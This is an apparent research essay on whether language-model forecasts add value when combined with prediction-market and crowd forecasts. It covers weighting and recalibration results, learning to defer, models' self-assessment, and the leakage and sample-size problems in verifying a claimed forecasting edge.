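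It calculated these weights once from all past questions and once from only those with the same source as the new question, then mixed the two sets. The nine sources were two prediction markets, two forecasting crowds and five kinds of data series. If the source had *n* resolved questions, its own weights made up *n*/(*n* + 50) of the mixture, which is half after 50 questions and 90% after 450. This method, called *shrinkage*, stops a few lucky results in a small source from having too much influence.

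The last step was to recalibrate new forecasts using the results of earlier ones. If the method's earlier forecasts of about 80% had come true 85% of the time, it would raise a new forecast of 80% to about 85%. It used the earlier forecasts as originally made, without recalculating them using weights learned later.

### What the models added

The best single model had 24.94% more error than the outside forecast, and the best combination of the four models without the outside forecast had 15.30% more. Adding the models to the outside forecast still cut its error by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Tiwari and colleagues had already recalibrated the outside forecast using past results, so little of this gain comes from correcting a simple bias in prices. However, the combination used a more flexible kind of recalibration, and the gain is about 3.1% against an outside forecast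 recalibrated in the same way.

The Brier score improved by 0.0025, about as much as it would from removing a five-point bias from every forecast. The models had outdated knowledge and no web search, so they were not adding recent news, but they may have added general knowledge, such as how often similar events happen.

A single set of weights for all sources cut the error by 1.91%, more than half of the full gain. Separate weights for each source added a statistically significant improvement, but its confidence interval included gains below the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More elaborate methods also used features of each question, such as the time remaining and how much the models disagreed. The best of these cut the error by 3.57%, which was not significantly better. This suggests that the record was useful mainly for estimating how far to trust the models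 overall and on each source, and that the details of a question added little.

| Source of the outside forecast | Questions | Improvement in Brier score | 95% confidence interval | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.00038 | −0.00010 to 0.00086 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.00371 | 0.00236 to 0.00506 | 5.1% |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.00305 | 0.00175 to 0.00435 | 5.2% |
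| INFER, a crowd-forecasting platform | 601 | 0.00477 | 0.00282 to 0.00672 | 6.7% |
| Statistical forecasts of US economic data | 214 | 0.00790 | 0.00309 to 0.01269 | 4.7% |
| Statistical forecasts of armed conflict | 72 | 0.00586 | −0.00064 to 0.01236 | 3.8% |
| Statistical forecasts of Wikipedia data | 61 | 0.00436 | −0.00114 to 0.00986 | 3.1% |
| Statistical forecasts of weather | 78 | 0.00013 | −0.00052 to 0.00078 | 0.1% |
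| Statistical forecasts of financial prices | 95 | 0.00032 | −0.00023 to 0.00087 | 0.1% |

Polymarket accounted for 38% of the questions but only about 6% of the total gain. The models helped much more on Manifold, where traders use play money, and on the two crowds. An analyst can find this kind of advantage and a user can act on it, but it is an advantage of the combined forecast, since the models alone were less accurate.

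A later test did not settle whether the gain lasts. On 1,173 questions with forecast dates on or after February 26, 2026, the improvement was 0.0023, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. If the models had added nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Tiwari and colleagues estimate that a reliable test would need about 1,800 separate events, but this one had 947.

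### Busy markets leave less to add

Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions by participation, measured by trading volume or number of forecasters. They ranked each source separately, then divided the questions into four equal groups.

| Participation | Average weight on the models | Improvement in Brier score on later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.202 | 0.00199 |
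| Second quarter | 0.149 | 0.00133 |
| Third quarter | 0.083 | 0.00070 |
| Highest quarter | 0.029 | 0.00015 |

The fall in the models' weight from 0.202 to 0.029 is hard to interpret because the method sets weights by source and date, not by participation. Each group should also contain about the same mix of sources, so the average weights could differ only if the busier questions tended to come at times when the weights were lower.

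The last column is better evidence because it comes from a separate analysis, in which the researchers fitted one weight for each group on the earliest 80% of questions and tested it on the latest 20%. The confidence interval for the improvement was 0.0012 to 0.0028 in the quietest group and included zero in the busiest.

This supports Lee and colleagues' suggestion, which they did not test, that models did well early in Kalshi's markets because few people had traded by then. It isn't conclusive. This analysis compared the combination with the raw outside forecast, so part of the gain in quiet markets may have come from correcting a simple bias. Busy and quiet markets may also cover different kinds of event.

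### Whether to show the model the consensus

When Tiwari and colleagues showed the small models the outside forecast, the models' forecasts lost useful disagreements along with useless ones. The combination value roughly halved, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, and the correlation between the models' forecasts and the outside one rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The models' combined weight fell from 0.133 to 0.063, whereas it would have risen to compensate if they had shrunk every disagreement by the same proportion.

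Someone who plans to combine the model's forecast with the market price should therefore get the forecast before showing the model the price. Showing the price first may work better if the forecast will be used by itself. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096.

A model can sometimes add useful information even after seeing the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied "mention markets", where people bet on which words a speaker will use. Giving the model the price as a baseline to evaluate produced better-calibrated forecasts, especially when the market was uncertain. Mixing those forecasts with the price improved them further.

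### Stronger models and stronger markets

The four models in the main test were small and had no access to news, so their weights are weak evidence about current systems. *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, tested a more capable system. Ten agents search for news and forecast separately, and a supervisor agent looks up the points they disagree on. A final adjustment moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge.

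The researchers had the system forecast 322 heavily traded markets from April and May 2025, each at five dates. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, where lower is better. The best mixture of the two gave 67% of the weight to the market and 33% to the system (95% confidence interval 12% to 47%). It scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone. A system with search may therefore deserve substantial weight even in the kind of market where small models added almost nothing.

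The weights came from all the other questions in the set, including later ones, so a user could not have calculated them at the time. The forecasts were also made after the outcomes were known, with filters to block later news. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the report acknowledges leaks in about 1.65% of search results and that the report's live test covered only 64 markets. There the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference that could easily be luck.

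On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best mixture gave the system 87% of the weight, and *AIA Forecaster* concludes that the market price added nothing. But the system's score in that comparison matches that of the version that had seen the price, so its forecasts probably already contained the market's information. The mixture scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075, which shows that weights learned from so few questions can make forecasts worse.

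Newer models have not always improved on the market. When Tao and colleagues combined the forecasts of four 2026 models with prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, even a mixture weighted towards the market did slightly worse than the market alone. Prices also tended to move away from a model's forecast when the two disagreed, so the models were not simply finding news before traders did. But the test had only 144 resolved questions, too few to detect a gain as small as 3%.

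### Learning when to defer

In a related field called *learning to defer*, researchers train a system to decide whether to answer a case itself or hand it to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the field to work in the 1950s on classifiers that could decline to answer. Madras and colleagues added the human expert in 2018, arguing that a system should consider how well the person will do as well as its own uncertainty.

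The system has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or defer to a person. The best rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right on that case as the classifier's most likely answer is. A model's ordinary confidence does not include this comparison. To learn it, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer.

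Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a practical training method that gives a classifier one extra option, asking a person, and rewards it for choosing that option on cases the person got right. The system then picks the option with the highest score. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work that extended the idea to choosing among several experts, each with their own costs.

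Deferring suits cases where a person's time is expensive or where nobody can average the answers, such as a choice between two diagnoses. It is less suitable for probabilities, because choosing one forecaster means giving the model a weight of either zero or one. The best weight in the worked example is 0.1, so a system that defers correctly would always use the consensus and gain nothing. A market price is also available on every question at no extra cost, so there is little reason to ignore it.

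Most of this research assumes that the person's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% early in the morning to about 72% a few hours later. A rule based on their average accuracy would defer too often by the end of the morning. Mou and colleagues gave the rejector a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right. With simulated experts, this consistently beat standard methods at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech.

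Such a system learns how well the person is performing only from the cases it hands over. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence about whether the radiologist has recovered. Forecasts combined with a public consensus avoid this problem, because both can be scored on every question.

### When the record runs out

A record describes a particular model, and companies replace their models often. In simulated bets by Gu and colleagues, the best weight was about zero for GPT-5.4 and almost 0.9 for Claude Fable 5. Using the wrong weight increases the expected squared error by E[*d*²] times the square of the mistake. If E[*d*²] is 0.04, a weight that is wrong by 0.4 adds 0.0064, more than twice the improvement Tiwari and colleagues got from using the models at all.

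A new model can build a record quickly by forecasting old questions, but its training data may contain the answers. Tiwari and colleagues required each forecast date to be at least 31 days after the model's knowledge cutoff, which leaves few usable questions for a newly released model.

Web search makes it harder to build a reliable record from past questions. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using filters to exclude later pages. The results still revealed the outcome almost outright for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the search service. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.137 with one service's filtered results, compared with 0.224 using results saved from the same service while the questions were open (lower is better). A record based on searches run after the outcomes were known would lead a user to trust the model far too much.

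New kinds of question have no record. If a source had no history, Tiwari and colleagues' method would use the overall weights, even though the models' value varied widely between the sources tested. For questions that take five years to resolve, a model will probably be obsolete before its record is long enough to use.

This method also gives the models no information about their own strengths. Their forecasts would be the same whether the method gave them a weight of 0.2 or zero. The information about where they help stays with the person or program that keeps the record, so a user who asks one of the models directly gets no benefit from it.

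### Giving a model its own record

Putting the record in the prompt might give the model some of this knowledge. The available tests suggest that doing so can make a model less overconfident, but they are weaker evidence that it helps the model tell which answers are right.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, had each model play a 50-round game, answering a question and stating its confidence in each round. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. The researchers then put a record of every round in the prompt, including a running note on whether the model was overconfident, and tested the model on other questions. The table compares results with and without this record. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and AUC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

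| Model | Calibration error, without and with the record | AUC, without and with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534, 0.474 | 0.565, 0.606 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452, 0.412 | 0.558, 0.651 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.159, 0.149 | 0.721, 0.692 |
| o3-mini | 0.101, 0.080 | 0.720, 0.684 |

Calibration improved for all four models. The two whose confidence had been least informative also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the other two got worse at it. Telling the models to reason step by step reduced calibration error much more than the record did, partly because it made their answers more accurate. The game used questions about common misconceptions, so its record may have been a poor predictor of how the models would do on the mathematics and trivia in the test.

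Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts, so each model's record came from the same kind of task it was about to attempt. By the ninth contract, most models were only slightly better at predicting which tasks they could do, and several smaller ones had become worse. All of them still overestimated their chance of success. Eight earlier results may be too few to learn from.

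A longer record helped somewhat in Blandfort and Pawar's tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour. The average correlation between the models' predictions and their actual behaviour rose from 0.04 without a record to 0.19 after they saw their measured behaviour in other situations. But when Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an outside analyst and made predictions from the same records, the correlation was 0.28. Models also did no better with their own record than with another model's, so they seem to have had no private knowledge to add to it.

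Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions about the behaviour in the training data, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviour. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

None of these tests included a human consensus. A more direct test would be to show a model its past results against Polymarket, INFER and other sources, then ask whether it will beat the consensus on new questions. Its answers would be useful only if they were better than weights calculated from the same results. The model probably has the best chance of doing better on a kind of question with no record, where it would have to work out which of its past results are relevant.

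## How could a claim to better judgment be verified?

Suppose a developer says that its model can tell where its forecasts will beat a prediction market's. A sceptic would want the model to name the kinds of question on which it will beat the market, and then make its forecasts, all before any outcome is known, because a good average score would not prove the claim.

### Naming the wins in advance

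The test starts with a fixed list of question classes, such as newly opened markets on economic data, and a rule that puts every question in exactly one class. The model then predicts whether it will beat, lose to or tie with the consensus in each class. Fixing the classes and predictions first prevents anyone from searching the results for a category in which the model happened to do well.

Chance is likely to distort a model's score in a category with few questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scored six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions in nine categories. On the 34 geopolitics questions that resolved after mid-2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102, making geopolitics one of its two best categories. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same questions, its worst category. Two other categories had only 14 questions each. The researchers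 did not compare the models with market prices, so a low score in a category could also mean its questions were easy.

The predicted losses matter as much as the predicted wins, because a model that predicts a win in every class has not shown that it can tell the classes apart.

A predicted tie needs a margin set beforehand, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Wilson reported a near-tie between bots and professionals, but the result left room for a gap of several points in either direction. To confirm a tie, the whole confidence interval must fall inside the margin. Tiwari and colleagues treated Brier score differences below 0.001 as too small to matter, which would be a reasonable choice.

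The test also needs a second list to compare with the model's. Someone who has read the published research could mark the classes without consulting the model, for example by predicting that the model will win wherever few people trade. If the model's list does no better, the model may have repeated what people already know about AI forecasting. Its list could still be useful, but a user could get the same benefit from the published research.

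### How outcomes leak into a test

The model should then forecast questions that are still open, and someone other than the developer should store each forecast with the time it was made. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls this kind of live test the gold standard. It can take months or years, so researchers often run a *backtest* instead, in which a model is supposed to forecast past events using only what people knew at the time. In practice, information about the outcomes leaks into the test.

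The choice of questions can leak answers. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher backtests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. Backtests use questions that have already resolved, and she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer must be no. *Pitfalls* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' test could have resolved only one way during the test period, and that at least 10% of those in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark, were trivial for the same reason.

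A live test can also be biased if it is scored before all its questions have resolved. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but it can't resolve no until 2030. An early score would therefore include events that have happened and leave out the cases where nothing happens. To avoid this, the test should have a fixed end date and include only questions that will resolve by then, whatever the answer.

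Questions written from news reports have a different flaw, since news mostly covers things that happened. One benchmark asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. A small language model from 2021, trained on earlier questions from that benchmark and given no news, got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right.

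Other leaks come from the model's training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge as guidance for users, but they don't guarantee it. *Pitfalls* describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model gave the correct date of a November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The answer might have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

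Testing a model on questions that resolved before its training cutoff can greatly inflate its score. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models on questions from Manifold, without web search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44.2% of the later ones. On the full set of 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had 35.8% more error than that of ten large ones. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, it had 8.9% more. Much of the large models' apparent skill therefore probably came from remembering outcomes.

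*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore information from after the forecast date fails because models cannot reliably judge when a piece of their knowledge dates from. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead trains separate models only on text up to a given year. This gives a cleaner backtest of those models, but it can't be applied to a commercial model that already exists. For existing models, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to have learned a company's past result in training, then tests whether remembered results affect its forecasts.

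Web search is often the largest source of leaked answers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports searches for pages on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the search engines' date filters set to exclude anything after each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

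Some of these pages had changed since publication. A database of North Korean missile tests dated from 2017, but its owners had added launches up to 2023. An old article can also have a sidebar with new headlines. Even a page that doesn't mention the event can reveal the answer. For a question on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a detailed timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 with no war in it.

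El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had revealed the answer. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer. This comparison exaggerates the effect of leaks on a typical backtest, where many questions have no such page and a model has to find the leaking page among dozens of clean ones. But the difference of 0.134 is over 50 times the gain that Tiwari and colleagues measured when they added models to the outside forecast.

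Better filters reduce the problem but don't remove it. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtests, screens search results before the model sees them. In a sample of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained a fact from after the cutoff. A model may read many results for each question. If it read 50, and these leaks were spread at random, it would see at least one leak on about half of the questions.

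Leaked answers are especially harmful in a test of comparative self-assessment because they are unlikely to affect all classes of question equally. Widely reported events probably leak more often than obscure ones. If a model predicted that it would beat the consensus on the most heavily reported subjects, its self-assessment could look accurate simply because more of those answers had leaked.

### Taking the consensus at the same moment

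In a convincing test, the model forecasts each question before and after seeing the consensus. It cannot copy the consensus in its first forecast, as long as its web search also excludes prediction markets and forecasting sites. The second forecast shows whether the model defers to the consensus when it should.

*Pitfalls* recommends measuring a system's edge over the crowd, and says that the system could then have open access to past market prices, since human forecasters also see the crowd's current forecast and have an incentive to improve on it. This is a fair test of whether the final forecast is useful. But showing small models the outside forecast roughly halved what they could add to it, so a test that recorded only the forecast made after seeing it might miss useful disagreements.

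The model's first forecast must be compared with the consensus at the time it was submitted. Dominus found that ten days of trading improved the Brier score of ForecastBench's market prices by 0.0076, three times the gain from Tiwari and colleagues' method. Using a price from a few days too early or too late could therefore create a false advantage or hide a real one. Tiwari and colleagues used the last price recorded at or before the forecast time. For US economic data, they used the figures available on that date, because statistical agencies often revise them later.

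Douven's study shows how hard it is to match the dates of a model's knowledge and a market's price afterwards. Manifold's closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098, compared with 0.273 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but traders had news right up to the close, while the model's knowledge ended in August 2025. Douven therefore looked up each market's last price before each model's training cutoff. Against those earlier prices, Claude's error was about twice the market's, down from almost three times. All 15 models were still less accurate than the market, with 1.61 to 2.64 times its error.

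This comparison favors the market because 156 of the 208 questions had already resolved by Claude's cutoff, and for those the last price before the cutoff was the closing price. If those prices were about as accurate as closing prices in general, the market would have scored roughly 0.23 on the 52 questions that were still open, close to the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Claude was right on fewer than half of the open questions, so it may well have done worse than the market there too, but the ratio of two is weak evidence of how much worse.

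The four models with the oldest cutoffs avoid this problem, because none of the questions had resolved by then. Their error was 1.63 to 1.80 times the market's. But about a quarter of the markets had no trades before the cutoffs. For these, Douven used the opening price, which the market's creator had sometimes set after the model's cutoff. Leaving out the doubtful cases did not put any model ahead of the market. A live test avoids both problems, since the organiser can save the market price when the forecast arrives.

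### How many questions it would take

For each question, an analyst subtracts the new forecast's squared error from the consensus's. The average of these differences is the gain. Their standard deviation, or spread, shows how much luck there is in a single result. The usual formula for the size of a test is:

events needed = (2.8 × spread / gain)²

The factor of 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists.

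In Tiwari and colleagues' main data, the spread was 0.0384 and the gain was 0.00254, so a test would need about 1,797 independent events to detect the gain reliably. Their later test had only 947, which gave it about an even chance, so its inconclusive result is weak evidence against the method.

Testing ten classes separately would need about 1,797 events in each, or 18,000 in total, if the gain and spread were the same in every class. The tests would also need a correction, because a model exactly as good as the consensus in every class would still have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of classes, so each class has to pass at 0.5%, which raises the number of events needed by about 70%.

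| True gain in Brier score | Events for a single test | Events per class, with ten classes | Total for ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11,600 | 19,700 | 197,000 |
| 0.00254 | 1,797 | 3,050 | 30,500 |
| 0.005 | 460 | 790 | 7,900 |
| 0.01 | 120 | 200 | 2,000 |

The table assumes the same spread in every row. The total for a gain of 0.00254 is nearly ten times the 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions that Dominus used to compare prices. If Tiwari and colleagues had split their 947 events evenly among ten classes, each class would have had about 95. A test on one class would then detect the gain about 10% of the time without the correction and less than 2% of the time with it.

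Large advantages are much easier to verify. Superforecasters beat ForecastBench's market prices by 0.0173 on 57 questions, and the confidence interval implies a spread of about 0.065 across questions. Verifying an advantage of that size would take about 110 questions, or 190 per class if ten classes were tested. It is therefore possible to test a model for a large advantage in a few kinds of question within a year or so, but testing for many small advantages is practically impossible.

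Confirming a tie is even harder. If the spread is 0.0384, a test needs about 15,500 events to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good forecasters are within 0.001 of each other.

A model that makes fewer claims needs a smaller correction. If it names only one class, it needs no correction for the others, just as Dominus applied none to the two ForecastBench entrants that other people had already singled out.

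A single test for the whole list would need fewer events. It would check whether the model gains more over the consensus in the classes it marked as wins than in those it marked as losses. Suppose half of the events fall in each group, and the model is better than the consensus by 0.00254 in the first and worse by 0.00254 in the second. The difference between the groups is twice as large as the gain, but it is also measured with twice the error. These effects cancel, so about 1,797 events would be enough in total, instead of 30,500. A positive result would show that the model can sort the classes, but not that it wins in any particular one.

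All these figures assume that the events are independent, and many are not. The result of a presidential election affects questions about trade, taxes and foreign policy for years. *Pitfalls* therefore recommends several test periods that do not overlap, so that one lucky guess about an election cannot decide the whole result.

Metaculus's FutureEval already meets several of these conditions, but its bots do not predict where they will win. The professionals also answered only 99 of the spring questions, which would leave about ten per class.

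### What coherence can reveal

Even when a question will not resolve for decades, or ever, we can check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured this by looking for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the model's own probabilities that makes money whatever happens.

Models estimated probabilities for the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that the return would be between −1 and 0, and a 38.33% chance that it would be between 0 and 1. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% when asked about the whole range from −1 to 1. If contracts paying $1 were priced at these probabilities, someone could buy a third of a contract on each half for a total of 26.11 cents and sell a third of a contract on the whole range for 27.22 cents. The payouts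 always cancel, which leaves a certain profit of 1.11 cents.

Incoherence like this proves that the forecasts could have been better. Raising the first two probabilities by 1.11 points and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent and reduces the total squared error by 0.00037, whatever the return turns out to be. The improvement is tiny, but it is certain before the outcome is known.

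Coherence does not show that a forecast is good. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts are perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

Across 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence is still a limited substitute for accuracy, because the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216 while the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100. The correlation also comes from a single kind of question, and it compares models with each other rather than with a crowd.

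The measure depends heavily on the prompt. When gpt-oss-120b answered all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that a phone battery was at 70%, increased it. A developer could therefore make a model look much more coherent without improving its knowledge of the stock market.

Andrews and Sarkar also applied the test to forecasts of returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score yet. The guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008 per dollar staked at all three horizons, more than three times the figure for gpt-oss-120b's next-day forecasts. A profit like this is a reason to distrust a model's long-range probabilities, though even a profit of zero would not be a reason to prefer them to a crowd's.

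### Waiting for better evidence

Another option for questions that are slow to resolve is to score both forecasts against a later, better-informed estimate. Suppose a market is at 70%, a model is at 55%, and a year later the market has moved to 60%. If we use 60% in place of the outcome, the market's squared error is 0.10² and the model's is 0.05², so the model's gain is 0.0075.

If the later price reflects the true odds, this equals the average gain from waiting for the outcome. The later price also depends much less on luck than a single outcome does, so a test that uses it could need fewer questions.

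The weakness of scoring a model against later prices is that those prices may still be wrong. If a crowd holds a mistaken belief for years, a model that avoided the mistake will score badly throughout, because it is being graded against the consensus again. Price movements are nevertheless informative when the crowd has learned something new. In Tao and colleagues' test on Polymarket and Kalshi, prices tended to move away from the models' forecasts, which counted against the models before any question had resolved.

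A model could also list early signs that would support its view over the crowd's. If it predicts faster adoption of a technology through 2040 than the market does, it can forecast sales for 2028. An accurate 2028 forecast would support the long-range one only to the extent that early sales predict later ones, and people may also disagree about how well they do.

### Does success on answerable questions carry over?

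The remaining approach is to test a model on questions that resolve and assume that its record applies to those that don't. *Pitfalls* gives two reasons to doubt this assumption. First, benchmark questions are an unusual selection. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions in one count, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates, such as whether a country would have more violent events next month than its recent average. A model could become very good at these questions without learning to judge whether a new alliance will last.

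The second reason is that newer models have later training cutoffs, so a backtest has to use events from the past few months. *Pitfalls* warns that success over short periods may not predict success over longer ones, and cites research on financial markets. Results over longer periods could be better or worse. In *TimeSeek*, models did best against Kalshi's prices when the markets had the longest left to run, but those markets were also new and thinly traded.

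An analyst could partly test the assumption that a model's edge on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. They could measure the edge in each class on questions that resolve within a month, then check whether the model has an edge in the same classes on questions that take a year. If the pattern held at one month, six months and a year, relying on it at three years would be more reasonable. The case would be weaker at twenty years, when the world may have changed in ways that none of the test questions covered.

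There is no such trend to extend for questions that never resolve. Nobody can observe whether a different interest rate decision would have prevented a recession, so we can't use real cases to compare a model's judgment with that of a panel of economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiments with the strategy game Freeciv avoid this problem because researchers can replay the game with a different decision. If a model beat experts there, it would show that the model can judge causes in Freeciv, but someone would still have to argue that an economy is similar enough to the game for the result to apply.
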